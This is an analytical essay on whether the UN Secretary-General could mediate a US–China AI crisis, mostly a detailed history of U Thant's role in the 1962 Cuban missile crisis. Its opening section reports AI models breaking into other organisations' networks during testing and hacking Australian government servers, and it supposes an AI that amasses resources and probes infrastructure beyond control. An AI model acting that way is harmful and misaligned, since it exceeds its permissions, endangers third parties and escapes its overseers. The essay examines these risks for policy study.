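# Could an international civil servant mediate a fast-moving AI crisis between rival powers?

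## The Secretary-General's office and the kinds of AI crisis

The Secretary-General of the United Nations heads the UN Secretariat, the organisation's permanent staff. The Secretary-General is an international civil servant, an official who works for an international organisation and may not take instructions from any government. Secretaries-general have also long tried to help governments resolve disputes, with mixed results. In the best-known case, U Thant, the Burmese diplomat who then held the post, passed proposals between Washington and Moscow during the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962.

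An AI incident is serious harm, or a near miss, caused by an AI system's malfunction, misuse or uncontrolled action. An AI crisis is a confrontation between states, set off by an AI incident or an AI development, that carries a risk of force and leaves little time to decide. Whether an international official could mediate such a crisis, especially between the United States and China, depends on what the official's office can do and what the rivals are disputing.

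### What the Charter gives the office

The legal basis for the Secretary-General's office is Chapter XV of the UN Charter, which covers the Secretariat in only five articles.

Under Article 97 of the UN Charter, the General Assembly, where every member state has one vote, appoints the Secretary-General. It acts on the recommendation of the Security Council, the fifteen-member body responsible for international peace. Five Council members (Britain, China, France, Russia and the United States) are permanent and hold a veto. A candidate needs nine votes and no veto, so any one of the five can block a candidate or refuse a Secretary-General a second term. In 1996 fourteen members backed a second term for Boutros Boutros-Ghali of Egypt, but the United States vetoed it and he left office.

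The contest to succeed António Guterres, whose term ends on 31 December 2026, has run into this rule. Its early stages were open. Governments nominate candidates, who publish a vision statement and their campaign finances and take part in webcast dialogues, as the United Nations' *Selection and Appointment of the Next Secretary-General* sets out. The Council's own straw polls are secret, though they leak. Xinhua's *UN Security Council holds 10th straw poll on secretary-general candidates* (2026) reported that Rebeca Grynspan of Costa Rica led the tenth, on 30 November, with eleven votes for and four against, two of the four from permanent members. According to ABC News' *UN still hasn't agreed on its next secretary-general* (2026), each of her three nearest rivals also faced opposition from at least one permanent member. The Charter has no rule for a Council that cannot agree, as Massoud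 (2026) pointed out in *What happens if the UN cannot agree on Antonio Guterres's successor?*, and some diplomats expect an under-secretary-general to fill in. If an AI crisis began in the first week of January, the UN could be under a caretaker.

The veto over appointments both helps and hinders a Secretary-General who tries to mediate. Any Secretary-General is someone both Washington and Beijing accepted, perhaps grudgingly, which few private go-betweens can claim. But one who wants a second term has a reason not to annoy either government, since either could veto it.

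Article 98 adds any functions that the main UN organs assign to the Secretary-General. This is important because the General Assembly can assign a task that a permanent member would veto in the Security Council.

Article 99 is the one power that the Secretary-General can use without anyone's permission. It allows him or her to bring before the Security Council "any matter which in his opinion may threaten" international peace and security. It doesn't require a dispute, an attack or a complaint from a government, so an AI system operating out of control across a border would qualify if the Secretary-General thought it dangerous enough. But the article only guarantees a hearing. Guterres invoked it over the war in Gaza in December 2023, and two days later the United States vetoed the resolution that followed. Invoking it is also a public act, which makes it awkward to use while trying to carry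 messages quietly.

Article 100 of the UN Charter bars the Secretary-General and the staff from seeking or receiving instructions from any government, and it commits every member state not to try to influence them. During the Cold War, people argued bitterly over whether any official could really be neutral between great powers. The article sets out only what officials and states have promised, which doesn't settle that question.

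The list of things the office lacks is longer. It has no troops of its own, since peacekeepers belong to the countries that lend them. It depends on member states for money, and Ian Johnstone, in allAfrica's *The Race for a New UN Chief* (2026), described the UN as short of cash and at odds with the United States, its most powerful member. It has no intelligence service, so in an AI crisis it could not independently check a data centre, a military network or a company's logs. It also has no leverage over a permanent member of the Security Council, which can veto any Council measure aimed at itself. A Secretary-General can still ring a president, probably get through, and suggest something, which in some crises would help a good deal.

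### Good offices, mediation, fact-finding, verification

Chapter XV names none of these four activities. They grew out of practice and out of tasks that UN organs assigned. People often treat them as one activity, which causes trouble later because each needs different staff and different consent.

Good offices are informal help to the parties in a dispute, such as carrying messages, hosting talks or suggesting terms. In 2017 Guterres brought the Greek Cypriot and Turkish Cypriot leaders together at a Swiss resort to discuss reuniting their island, but they did not reach a settlement.

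In mediation, the third party goes further into the substance and helps the sides reach an agreement, which they remain free to refuse. In July 2022 the UN and Turkey brokered a deal under which Russia let grain ships leave Ukrainian ports. Russia and Ukraine signed separate copies so that neither had to sign with the other. This was a small form of face-saving, which lets a party retreat without seeming to yield to its rival. Russia left the deal a year later, and the UN could not stop it.

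Fact-finding uses people both sides can accept to establish what happened. In 1984 Javier Pérez de Cuéllar, then Secretary-General, sent four specialists to Iran, which had accused Iraq of gassing its soldiers. They found evidence of mustard gas and the nerve agent tabun, but their report did not name Iraq. Fact-finding can therefore omit attribution (working out who or what caused an incident and whether anyone intended it), which is usually what the accuser wants most.

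Verification means checking whether a party is keeping a promise it has made. When the Soviet Union agreed in 1988 to withdraw from Afghanistan, the Secretary-General sent about fifty military observers to watch the troops leave.

A Secretary-General can begin good offices by telephone within an hour. The other activities are slower and more intrusive the more they depend on physical evidence. The specialists of 1984 needed a government to host them and samples to test, but specialists in an AI case would need server logs, perhaps model weights (the numbers that make up a trained AI system), and the cooperation of a private company with secrets to protect.

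### Three kinds of AI crisis

In a runaway-system crisis, an AI system malfunctions or acts beyond its operators' control and harms another country. Small versions have already happened. *AI Almost Started a U.S.–China War* (Biddle, 2026) recounts how systems from OpenAI and Anthropic, two American frontier developers (companies that train the most capable AI models), unexpectedly broke into other organisations' networks during internal testing. In September 2026, during a state visit to Washington by the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, news broke that an OpenAI model had hacked into Australian government servers. *US v China* (Alpert, 2026), published in The Straits Times, argues that the episode gave the two powers a reason to agree on guard rails. Australia is an American ally, and the same break-in at a Chinese ministry would have been far more dangerous.

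In such a case, the two sides dispute control and responsibility. The operator's government wants its rival to believe that the incident was an accident and is over. The victim wants to know whether the system has really stopped, how much the operator knew beforehand, and who will pay. A go-between could pass on a technical warning before the operator's government is ready to admit anything to its rival. It could also find engineers acceptable to both sides to confirm the shutdown, and propose a standstill, a temporary and mutual halt to the most dangerous moves, while the engineers work.

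The office's obvious weakness is speed. *The U.S. and China Need an AI Incidents Hotline* (Ruhl, 2024) describes two hypothetical crises. In one, an American autonomous system loses touch with its swarm in the South China Sea. In the other, a civilian AI in a third country starts accumulating resources on the world's stock markets and probing critical infrastructure, leaving Washington and Beijing only minutes to respond together. No official in New York could help within minutes. With a day or two, however, the UN would be fairly well suited to the third-country crisis, because a hotline between the two rivals does not reach the government of the country where the AI is located.

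A suspected-attack crisis begins when one state believes that another has attacked it with AI. The dispute is almost entirely about who was responsible. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) expect AI to make some attacks hard to trace. The accuser's best evidence probably comes from intelligence sources that it will not reveal, and the accused can hardly prove its innocence without opening its own networks to inspection. A neutral office could receive material from each side in confidence, have specialists examine it, and report an independent finding. But without an intelligence service, it would depend on what the two governments chose to hand over. A careful finding also takes weeks, so a standstill would have to come first.

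Something close to this kind of crisis occurred in spring 2026, during the war between the United States and Iran. *AI-generated report nearly sparked US military action against China* (Menon, 2026) relays CNN's account that an analyst at US Special Operations Command used a chatbot to study a Chinese ship's manifest. The chatbot combined open sources with classified signals intelligence and wrongly concluded that the ship was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons programme. The analyst used AI again to format the finding as a standard intelligence report, which then circulated through the military. By some accounts armed personnel were preparing to board, and by others aircraft were already in the air, when officials examined the report more closely and called off the operation.

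In this case AI produced a false belief inside one government, but there was no AI attack. It is still a hard case for anyone who hopes for a mediator, because the error and the correction both happened within the American military, and a Secretary-General could not have offered help in a confrontation that no outsider knew was coming.

An arms-race flashpoint can arise without any incident, when one state fears that its rival is about to gain a decisive lead in AI and considers sabotage to prevent it. The best-known theory of this situation is mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM), which Hendrycks and colleagues named after the mutual assured destruction of nuclear strategy. It concerns superintelligence, AI vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. According to the theory, a rival that builds superintelligence and controls it can dominate everyone else, and if the rival loses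 control of it, everyone suffers. A government that takes either possibility seriously has a motive to wreck the project before it is finished, and can escalate from covert sabotage to open cyberattacks to physical strikes on data centres. The theory holds that neither side makes an all-out bid for superintelligence because each knows the other can respond this way.

*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) cites several critics of the theory, including Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney, whose essay is titled *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, replied that states would probably threaten sabotage whether or not anybody recommends it, so the useful work is in measures that keep the threats stable. *Against racing to AGI* (2025), which is favorable to deterrence, describes a way it could go wrong.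 (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is AI that matches people across the board.) If better surveillance and security made AI projects very hard to sabotage covertly or by hacking, states would lose their milder options and be left with the threat of a missile strike.

A piece of arithmetic shows why this differs from a nuclear standoff. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) asks how valuable victory must be before a first strike is worth trying. Let V be the value of winning, π the probability that the strike disarms the enemy, D the damage if it fails and I the upfront cost. The strike breaks even when πV − (1 − π)D − I = 0, which gives

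V* = (I + (1 − π)D) / π.

If I = 10 and D = 1,000, the prize must be worth about 122 to justify a strike with a 90% chance of working, and 9,100 to justify one with a 10% chance. An arsenal that can survive a first strike and hit back pushes π, the chance of success, towards zero and the threshold towards infinity, so waiting is safe. In a race to AGI, according to the paper, there is no such second strike, so waiting protects nobody. The loser gets roughly nothing, and also shares the ruin if the winner's AI escapes control.

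That conclusion depends heavily on the assumption that the first state to reach AGI dominates all the others in every domain. If AGI gives a smaller advantage, or the rival can catch up, waiting regains some value. MAIM can be read as an attempt to supply the missing second strike by moving it to before the race is won. In either case, each government's decision depends on what it believes about the other's progress, and those beliefs may be badly wrong.

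The parties to an arms-race flashpoint disagree about how far along the rival is, what it intends to do with its lead, and which line, once crossed, would justify sabotage. Hendrycks and colleagues propose inspections, verification and a joint off-switch. Somebody has to run these, and neither state will readily admit the other's inspectors to its most secret data centres. A go-between could offer inspectors from elsewhere, a definition of the line that neither side had drafted, or a pause in a particular training run. These would require much more than passing on a message about a stray drone, and the Secretariat today has few of the technical staff needed.

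Real cases will shift from one kind to another. A state whose AI system has gone out of control will call it a malfunction, but a state that had attacked on purpose would say the same. And where rivals are known to be considering sabotage, a developer whose data centre catches fire will not assume the fire was an accident.

### What two rivals with a direct line would still lack

In 1962, go-betweens may have been useful partly because other channels were slow. Ruhl recounts that Anatoly Dobrynin, the Soviet ambassador in Washington, remembered his embassy handing its telegrams to a messenger and praying that he went straight to the Western Union office. Washington and Moscow set up their hotline the following year. Washington and Beijing have had their own lines for decades, and ABC News' *China and the US agree* (2026) reported that in September 2026 they agreed to add an incident channel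 for AI, so these powers no longer need the UN to carry messages between them.

A direct line between rivals can be enough. Ruhl cites the reported 2020 call in which General Mark Milley, the top American officer, assured his Chinese counterpart that no surprise attack was coming. But the other side may not answer, and Ruhl says Chinese officials did not during the spy balloon affair of 2023. Even when someone does answer, any assurance comes from the rival, whose word is in doubt.

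A third party is useful only if it can supply something that a direct line between the rivals cannot: a finding that both sides believe, terms that neither could propose without seeming weak, or contact with a government that has stopped taking its rival's calls. The test for each crisis and experiment is therefore whether the two rivals, with a working line between them, would have reached the same outcome without a third party.

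## U Thant in the Cuban missile crisis, October 1962

On 16 October 1962 President John F. Kennedy learned that the Soviet Union was building nuclear missile sites in Cuba. He and a group of advisers called ExComm argued in secret for six days over whether to bomb the sites, invade the island or negotiate. They settled on a naval blockade, which they called a "quarantine" because a blockade is legally an act of war. Kennedy announced it on television on 22 October, and it took effect on 24 October, with Soviet ships still heading for Cuba.

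Historians can follow U Thant's part in the crisis almost by the hour, because Kennedy taped ExComm's meetings, the State Department kept notes of its telephone calls, and researchers have since found papers in Moscow and in the UN archives. *Unsung Mediator* (Dorn and Pauk, 2009) is the most detailed account of what Thant did, and it gives him a great deal of credit.

Washington had expected to present its case at the UN and perhaps to get inspectors from it, but nobody in ExComm seems to have expected Thant to act on his own. On 20 October an American admiral told Thant's military adviser, General Indar Jit Rikhye, about the missiles, and Rikhye came back from a Pentagon briefing with an album of photographs. So Thant knew about the missiles two days before the public did.

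### The appeal of 24 October

On the 24th almost half the UN's member states, most of them non-aligned, urged Thant to act as a go-between. The representative of Cyprus had organised them. Thant was still only acting Secretary-General and would need the votes of both superpowers to keep the job, but within a few hours he had annoyed both.

At 2:30 pm New York time, Thant told Adlai Stevenson, the American ambassador to the UN, that he would send identical messages to Kennedy and to Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, at 6 pm. Stevenson asked him to wait 24 hours. Thant refused, and when Stevenson came back at 5 pm the messages had already gone. Dean Rusk, the secretary of state, was telling ExComm at that hour what to expect. Kennedy told Rusk to get back to Stevenson, but it was too late to delay the messages.

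The messages proposed a standstill of two to three weeks. Moscow would voluntarily stop shipping arms to Cuba, Washington would voluntarily suspend the quarantine, and the parties would use the time to talk.

The Americans objected that the standstill did not cover the missiles already in Cuba or the crews working on the launch sites, so the United States would give up its main means of pressure while the missiles came closer to working. Thant had also made the appeal public, and the Americans feared that world opinion would push them into accepting it. When Kennedy read the text over the telephone to Harold Macmillan, the British prime minister, Macmillan called it "a very dangerous message".

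Valerian Zorin, the Soviet ambassador to the UN, objected for nearly the opposite reason. In *Telegram from Soviet delegate to the United Nations V. A. Zorin*, Zorin (1962) told Moscow he had protested that Thant was putting a country that imposed a blockade on the same level as countries engaged in normal shipping. He thought Thant's most urgent duty was to press Washington to lift the blockade. Thant did not alter the messages for either ambassador, but he granted one request from Stevenson by calling for a halt to military construction in Cuba in his speech to the Security Council that night. When Zorin repeated his complaint the next day, Thant lost patience and invited Zorin to condemn him openly in the Council.

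Zorin had been speaking without instructions, and Khrushchev then undercut him. At about 3:30 pm on the 25th, Thant received a cable from Khrushchev welcoming the initiative and agreeing to the proposal outright (Khrushchev 1962, *N.S. Khrushchov's Reply on U Thant's Appeal*). He gave up little by agreeing, since the quarantine would lift and work on the sites could go on. American intelligence officers likewise concluded that day, in a note included in the State Department's *Cuban Missile Crisis and Aftermath*, that Moscow wanted to end the quarantine and keep the missiles.

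The Soviet foreign ministry sent the leadership the version of U Thant's appeal that Zorin (1962) forwarded in *Telegram from the Soviet Ministry of Foreign Affairs to V. V. Kuznetsov*. At least in the English translation, that version mentions only the suspension of the quarantine and omits the halt to arms shipments. Zorin's other telegram included both, so Khrushchev probably knew what he was accepting.

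Kennedy never accepted the standstill that Thant proposed on 24 October, so it never took effect. His officials spent much of a day arguing about how stiff the reply should be. The State Department's *Memorandum of telephone conversation between Cleveland and Ball, October 24* records Harlan Cleveland, an assistant secretary of state, complaining that Stevenson was "kicking like a steer" over the draft. Stevenson read it as a refusal even to talk unless Moscow first stopped the building work and let in UN observers. On the 25th Kennedy cut a clause because it might look as if the United States was willing to accept a pause, according to the department's *Memorandum of telephone conversation between McGeorge Bundy and Ball, October 25* (1962). That memorandum is timed 3:30 pm, but Dorn and Pauk have the reply going out at 2:19 pm, so one of the times is wrong. The quarantine lasted until 20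 November, apart from a break while Thant was in Havana.

### The appeal of 25 October

Late on the 24th Kennedy received a letter from Khrushchev refusing to tell Soviet captains to obey the American navy. A Soviet tanker, the *Bucharest*, was nearing the quarantine line. At about 10:30 pm George Ball, the under secretary of state, told Kennedy that they had no option but to test the blockade in the morning. At 11:15 pm Kennedy rang Ball again. He wanted to give the Soviets a way to stop their ships "without looking like they completely crawled down", and he thought Thant should be the one to ask them to stop.

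The idea of going through Thant had an effect before he had heard of it. According to the State Department's *Memorandum of telephone conversation between McGeorge Bundy and Ball, October 24*, Bundy, Kennedy's national security adviser, told Ball that the navy planned to challenge a ship at 2 am. Bundy said that if they were going to try Thant, they ought to leave the *Bucharest* alone through the night. The tanker's crew later reported a cargo of oil, and the navy let the ship pass.

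Around midnight Stevenson got Thant out of bed. The State Department's *Memorandum of telephone conversation between Stevenson and Ball, October 25* records Stevenson's account. He told Thant he had alarming news about a possible clash the next day, but did not mention the text Washington had already prepared. Thant replied that he was afraid he had no way of sending a cable at that hour, and that he didn't understand all of this but would do it.

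| New York time | Event | Hours and minutes since Kennedy's idea |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 24 October, 11:15 pm | Kennedy suggests to Ball that Thant ask Moscow to hold its ships | 0:00 |
| 11:45 pm | Ball puts the idea to Stevenson, who then rings Thant | 0:30 |
| 25 October, 2:00 am | Rusk cables Stevenson the exact wording | 2:45 |
| 10:30 am | Stevenson hands Thant a typed page | 11:15 |
| 2:26 pm | Thant sends his second pair of appeals | 15:11 |
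| 26 October, 1:00 pm | Zorin hands Thant Khrushchev's acceptance | 37:45 |

The longest delay before the appeals went out was the eight and a half hours between Rusk's cable and Stevenson's visit, mostly overnight in New York. Thant needed almost four more hours after he received the text. Moscow did not yet know about the idea, so nobody was negotiating with it during this time.

Dorn and Pauk found the page in the UN archives, with the date, the time and Stevenson's name noted in the corner. It has four points for Thant to make to Khrushchev. Thant was to express concern that Soviet ships might have orders to challenge the quarantine, and that a clash would wreck any chance of talks. He was also to express hope that the ships would stay out of the interception area for a limited time, and his own confidence that, if they did, the United States would avoid a direct confrontation. His message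 to Khrushchev followed these points almost word for word. He sent Kennedy a matching request to have American vessels do everything possible to avoid a confrontation. Cleveland later claimed that the Americans had written that request too.

This makes it harder to see Thant as neutral. Despite the Charter's ban on taking instructions from governments, he sent out one government's draft under his own name without telling the other. Partly in his defence, he was free to refuse, as he had refused Stevenson the day before, and he asked something of both sides. Mediators often present one party's idea as their own because the other party then finds it easier to accept. But if Khrushchev had learned within the week who wrote the appeal, Thant could no longer have acted as a go-between.

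Khrushchev accepted. He wrote that he had ordered Soviet vessels not yet in the interception area to stay out of it, but warned that he could not keep ships idle at sea for long. Dorn and Pauk date the arrival of his reply to the morning of the 26th, while Zorin (1962), in *Telegram from Soviet delegate to the UN Zorin to USSR Foreign Ministry*, put the delivery at 1 pm. Zorin also reported that Thant wanted to publish all the letters at once and had hinted that they would show the world that Moscow was working for peace and Washington was not. Zorin may have been exaggerating to please his ministry. If he wasn't, Thant was flattering the Soviets a day after sending them an American text.

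In a second *Telegram from Soviet delegate to the United Nations V. A. Zorin* (1962), about a meeting that evening, Zorin wrote that Thant expected the pause to last two to five days. The two men then could not agree on inspection. The United States would now consider Thant's original standstill of two to three weeks if somebody checked that ships bound for Cuba carried no arms. Thant suggested that UN delegates from neutral countries or the Red Cross do this. Zorin answered that the Soviet Union would keep its word, so no checks were necessary.

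### Missiles for a pledge

Thant had hinted in his Security Council speech on the 24th that the Soviet weapons might be removed if the United States promised not to invade Cuba. Nobody took up the suggestion. On the 26th he told Zorin that he had got the idea from a speech Cuba's president, Osvaldo Dorticós, gave to the General Assembly on 8 October. Dorticós had said that Cuba would not need its weapons if Washington gave effective guarantees against invasion.

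That day Thant pressed the idea on Stevenson in the afternoon, Zorin in the evening, and Cuba's delegate. He also telephoned Rusk, which was unusual for him, and proposed a narrower version in which the United States would promise not to attack during the weeks of negotiation in return for a verified halt to work on the missiles.

The same bargain reached Kennedy by two other routes that day. A KGB officer, Alexander Feklisov, described it to John Scali, a journalist with contacts in the State Department. In the evening a long letter arrived from Khrushchev, offering to remove the missiles in return for a pledge not to invade. Dorn and Pauk count this as a success for Thant's persistence, but the timing doesn't fit this well. When Thant met Stevenson that afternoon it was about 11 pm in Moscow, and Khrushchev had very likely already dictated his letter. Thant's public hint on the 24th could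 have influenced him, but the historians Ernest May and Philip Zelikow have suggested that a Soviet official in New York may instead have given Thant the idea on Khrushchev's behalf.

On the 27th Khrushchev added a demand that the United States withdraw its Jupiter missiles from Turkey. The same day a missile battery in Cuba shot down an American U-2 spy plane and killed the pilot, and the Joint Chiefs of Staff formally recommended a massive air strike on Cuba within two days. Kennedy publicly accepted the offer of the 26th and ignored the newer one. That night his brother Robert, the attorney general, met alone with the Soviet ambassador, Anatoly Dobrynin. In *Dobrynin's Cable to the Soviet Foreign Ministry* (1962), the ambassador reported hearing that the American military was demanding permission to return fire. Robert Kennedy also promised that the Jupiters would leave Turkey, on condition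 that the promise stay secret.

Kennedy had a fallback in case Khrushchev refused. He had Rusk give Andrew Cordier, a former UN under-secretary-general then at Columbia University, a statement proposing a public trade of the missiles in Cuba for those in Turkey. On a signal from Rusk, Cordier would pass it to Thant, who would put it forward as his own. Kennedy could then say yes to the UN, which would be much easier to explain to Turkey and the other NATO allies than saying yes to Khrushchev. Rusk never gave the signal, because on the morning of the 28th Radio Moscow announced that the missiles were leaving.

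The Cordier plan did not affect the outcome, but it is good evidence about Kennedy's thinking. Two days after using Thant to help Khrushchev retreat gracefully, Kennedy was preparing to use him for a retreat of his own. However, the story rests largely on the memory of Rusk, who disclosed it only in 1987.

### Havana and the missing inspectors

Kennedy and Khrushchev had agreed, without asking Fidel Castro, that the UN would check the withdrawal of the Soviet missiles. Castro was furious and answered with five demands, including an end to the economic blockade and American withdrawal from the naval base at Guantánamo. Thant announced that he would fly to Havana, and Kennedy suspended the quarantine and the flights over Cuba during the visit.

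Thant and Castro met on the afternoon of 30 October. American radio stations had been reporting that Thant was coming to inspect, and Castro kept bringing this up. Thant broke off the meeting after two and a quarter hours. He told the American mission that it was the most trying encounter he had ever had, according to the State Department's *Telegram 1585 from USUN, November 1*. Castro was calmer when they met again the next morning, but he still refused any inspection on Cuban soil or from the air, and would not even let Thant leave one or two aides behind.

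Thant did make some smaller gains. Castro agreed to return the pilot's body and to cut the criticism of Khrushchev from a speech he was about to broadcast. The Soviet ambassador and the general in charge of the missiles came to Thant's villa and told him how the dismantling was going, with numbers and dates. At ten that night, back in New York, Thant passed this on to Stevenson and to John McCloy, Kennedy's chief negotiator. According to a handwritten record of the conversation in the UN Archives (1962), the Soviets started work at five on the Sunday afternoon and promised to bulldoze the sites by Friday.

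The Soviets also invited Thant to look at a missile site. He declined, on Rikhye's advice, saying their spoken assurances were enough. Accepting might well have enraged Castro, but Thant gave up what may have been the UN's only chance to see a site for itself.

Several other schemes for inspection then failed. Thant proposed that Red Cross staff inspect Soviet ships at sea. Both superpowers agreed at first, which kept the talks moving, but the inspections never took place. The State Department's *Telegram 1781 from USUN, November 14* records that in mid-November Thant told the Americans that Castro insisted on reciprocity in any inspection. A joint Soviet and Cuban draft would have let inspectors from non-aligned countries into Cuba if they could also inspect in Florida.

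In the end the Americans verified the missiles' removal themselves. Their ships and planes came close to the departing Soviet vessels, whose crews pulled back the canvas so that observers could count the missiles. The details came out of talks that Thant hosted, but no UN official verified anything. The method worked because missiles are large enough to count from a passing ship, so it would not work for model weights.

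Cleveland said years later that the Americans had never thought Castro would agree to inspection. They wanted someone else to ask him. Thant had access to Castro, whom Washington could not approach and Moscow had just humiliated. No direct line between the superpowers could have supplied that access, but it gave Thant no power to change Castro's mind about sovereignty.

### How much Thant changed

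The best evidence that Thant's mediation mattered is that Kennedy and Rusk cited it as a reason to wait. At about 6 pm on the 25th, Kennedy told Macmillan that he did not want to sink a ship while Thant was supposedly arranging for the Russians to stay away, "so we have to let some hours go by". The next morning Rusk argued in ExComm for giving the Thant talks 24 hours before adding fuel to the list of banned cargoes. He also wanted to hold off on night surveillance flights with flares. These remarks were taped as the decisions were being made, so they are stronger evidence than any memoir.

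Kennedy was already being careful before Thant wrote to anyone. On the morning of the 24th, as soon as he heard that Soviet ships might be turning, he ordered the aircraft carrier *Essex* not to engage them and to give them time to turn around. Perhaps he would have found a reason to wait on the 25th even without Thant's appeal.

There were also fewer Soviet ships approaching the blockade than people thought, and Thant's intervention did not turn back the ones that mattered most. Dobbs (2008) plotted their positions from Soviet and American records in *One Minute to Midnight*. Khrushchev ordered sixteen missile-carrying ships to reverse course at about 10 am Moscow time on the 23rd, some 38 hours before Thant's first appeal left New York. On the morning of the 24th, when ExComm expected a clash, the nearest of them were more than 500 nautical miles from the blockade line and sailing home.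 Stevenson was therefore wrong about these ships when he told a Senate committee in 1963 that Thant's intervention "led to the diversion of the Soviet ships". Dorn and Pauk write that accepting Thant's appeal helped Khrushchev save face as he ordered most of the ships back, but he had given that order two days before he accepted the appeal.

By the time of Thant's appeal of 25 October, the ships it could still affect were mainly tankers and vessels with non-military cargo. A clash over one of them could still have escalated, partly because Khrushchev had left four submarines with nuclear torpedoes near the quarantine line. The American navy was using practice depth charges to force submarines to the surface. Washington had warned Moscow directly what the explosions would mean, but nobody told the crews. Thant's appeals dealt with ships bound for Cuba and did nothing about this danger either.

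The case that Thant helped Khrushchev save face rests on Kennedy saying plainly that this was his aim, and on Khrushchev then complying. The usual rival explanation, American military readiness, is largely compatible with this one, because fear of war explains why Khrushchev wanted to stop, and Thant gave him a respectable way to do it. According to Dorn and Pauk, Khrushchev learned on the 26th that American forces had moved to DEFCON 2, one step short of war, and that American hospitals were preparing for casualties. He then sent instructions to accept Thant's proposal and dictated his letter to Kennedy.

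Khrushchev turned his missile ships around on 23 October without a third party helping him save face. On the 28th he announced a far bigger retreat over the radio, in reply to a letter from Kennedy, and all he had to show for it in public was the American pledge not to invade Cuba. Face-saving by a third party seems to have made a small Soviet concession easier and quicker, but the evidence doesn't support the view that the large ones depended on it.

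It is harder to credit Thant with the formula, because Khrushchev's letter would have offered Kennedy the same bargain that evening without him. His strongest claim is that he had stated it publicly two days earlier. The assurances he carried were useful, but in at least one case unnecessary. When another ship, the *Grozny*, approached the quarantine line on the 27th, Kennedy asked Thant to tell the Soviets exactly where the line ran. The State Department's *Memorandum of conversation between Georgi Kornienko and Richard H. Davis, October 27* shows that American officials sent the same message directly to the Soviet embassy and to the foreign ministry in Moscow.

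Thant had no part in the American promise to remove missiles from Turkey, but that promise may not have been decisive. On the morning of the 28th, before Dobrynin's report of it had arrived, Khrushchev told the Soviet leadership that they faced nuclear catastrophe and must retreat. He had just heard that a U-2 had been shot down over Cuba, and Castro was warning him that an American invasion was almost inevitable. There is little sign that Thant influenced the decision.

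Dorn and Pauk give Thant more credit. They rank Kennedy's use of a skilled intermediary as equal in importance to his resolve, and they blame Thant's absence from most histories on the story of American toughness that prevailed after the crisis. They have a point about that story. Robert Kennedy's posthumous memoir, *Thirteen Days*, omitted the promise to remove American missiles from Turkey because its editor, Theodore Sorensen, had cut it, as he admitted in 1989. Keller (2019), in *'Responsibility of the Great Ones'*, also finds earlier writers too dismissive. She argues that Latin American governments helped shape the peaceful outcome through the UN and the Organization of American States, which would spread the credit beyond Thant.

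Thant's most recent advocate is his grandson, the historian Thant Myint-U, whose biography *Peacemaker* came out in September 2025. It calls Thant "a central figure in averting nuclear catastrophe" (quoted in Kirkus Reviews' *Peacemaker*). According to Publishers Weekly's *The Peacemaker*, the book describes the same mechanism as the Stevenson page, in which Thant restated each superpower's demands as UN initiatives so that neither felt it was losing face. Thant Myint-U (2025), in *U Thant helped save the world from nuclear war in 1962*, says people forgot his grandfather's role because many others were keen to claim credit and Thant's position often prevented him from doing so. That is plausible, but much of the praise comes from people with a stake in it, including Stevenson, whose own post was at the UN. Kennedy's famous line that Thant had "put the world deeply in his debt" comes from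 a magazine article published a year after the president's death.

Judging by the documents, Thant probably reduced the risk of a naval incident on 25 and 26 October somewhat, but the missiles would likely have left Cuba without him. Had the 1963 hotline existed, it would have carried Kennedy's request to Moscow in minutes, but Kennedy thought the request was hard for Moscow to accept precisely because it came from him.

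The crisis shows that an international official can serve as a channel between nuclear rivals. Kennedy chose to speak to Khrushchev through Thant, gave his reason at the time, and Khrushchev agreed within a day. But one case can't show how often this would work, especially one that historians study so closely partly because it ended well. Several other pressures were also pushing Khrushchev the same way that week, so we can't know what he would have done without Thant.

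The ships' slow speed also helped. A freighter at fifteen knots covers about 230 nautical miles in fifteen hours, the time Kennedy's idea took to go out from New York, and the interception zone extended 500 miles from Cuba. When the *Bucharest* reached the zone too early, Kennedy could leave it alone.

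## Other Cold War crises in which the Secretary-General was used, refused or too late

The Secretary-General had the same Charter powers in every Cold War crisis, but governments' willingness to deal with him varied. Comparing the other crises with October 1962 helps to show which of Thant's advantages mattered. The crises differed in five ways: whether both sides wanted a way out, whether either side thought the Secretary-General partisan, whether he had a proposal that neither side could make itself, whether he knew of the danger in time, and whether a better go-between was available.

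### Trygve Lie in Berlin and Korea

Trygve Lie, a Norwegian labour lawyer and former foreign minister in Norway's wartime exile government, became the first Secretary-General in 1946. At first he tried to mediate. In June 1948 the Soviet Union closed the routes into West Berlin, and the Western powers supplied the city by air. *The most impossible job in the world* (Ravndal, 2016) recounts that six neutral members of the Security Council drafted a compromise that autumn and let the Western powers suggest changes before presenting it. The Soviet Union vetoed it. Lie and Herbert Evatt, the Australian president of the General Assembly, then publicly urged all four occupying powers to start talks immediately. Moscow welcomed the appeal. The American secretary of state and his aides thought it "ill-advised and disturbing" because it seemed to blame both sides equally.

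The blockade ended in May 1949, after the American diplomat Philip Jessup and the Soviet diplomat Yakov Malik worked out a deal in secret meetings. Ravndal argues that the failed UN efforts gave the two powers time to reach it. That may be true, but the airlift gave them far more time, and the rivals settled the matter between themselves.

When North Korea invaded the South in June 1950, Lie gave up mediating. He broke with custom by speaking first at the emergency meeting of the Security Council, and he told the members that they had a "clear duty" to act. He had met an American diplomat, Ernest Gross, beforehand to plan what each of them would say. Nobody vetoed the resolution, because the Soviet Union was boycotting the Council for refusing to seat the Chinese Communists. *Chief Administrator or Political ‘Moderator’?* (Barnes, 2019) describes how Lie, sharing a car with Malik around this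 time, asked him to take the Soviet seat, and Malik declined.

In July Lie asked the member states for ground troops. American diplomats had persuaded him that the request would be more effective coming from him than from Washington, and he was openly helping one side fight a war. Thant also acted at American prompting when he used Stevenson's draft in 1962, but he asked something of both powers, and Khrushchev did not know who had written the text.

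That autumn the Soviet Union vetoed a second term for Lie. It proposed a Polish candidate, who received only the Soviet vote, according to a State Department record of the October ballot. Washington would accept nobody but Lie, and the General Assembly extended his term for three years. Andrei Vyshinsky, the Soviet foreign minister, had called him an American stooge and said Moscow would never recognise the extension, according to *Time*'s *Three Years More*. Taking the American side did not protect Lie in New York either. Urquhart recalls in *Character Sketches* that he came under attack from the Soviet Union on the left and Senator Joseph McCarthy on the right. He resigned in November 1952.

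One of Lie's biographers, James Barros, called him a lackey of the West. Barnes defends him, pointing out that Lie took no instructions from Washington, sometimes disagreed with it and did nothing the Charter forbade. That is a reasonable legal defence, but it did not help Lie with a government that had stopped dealing with him.

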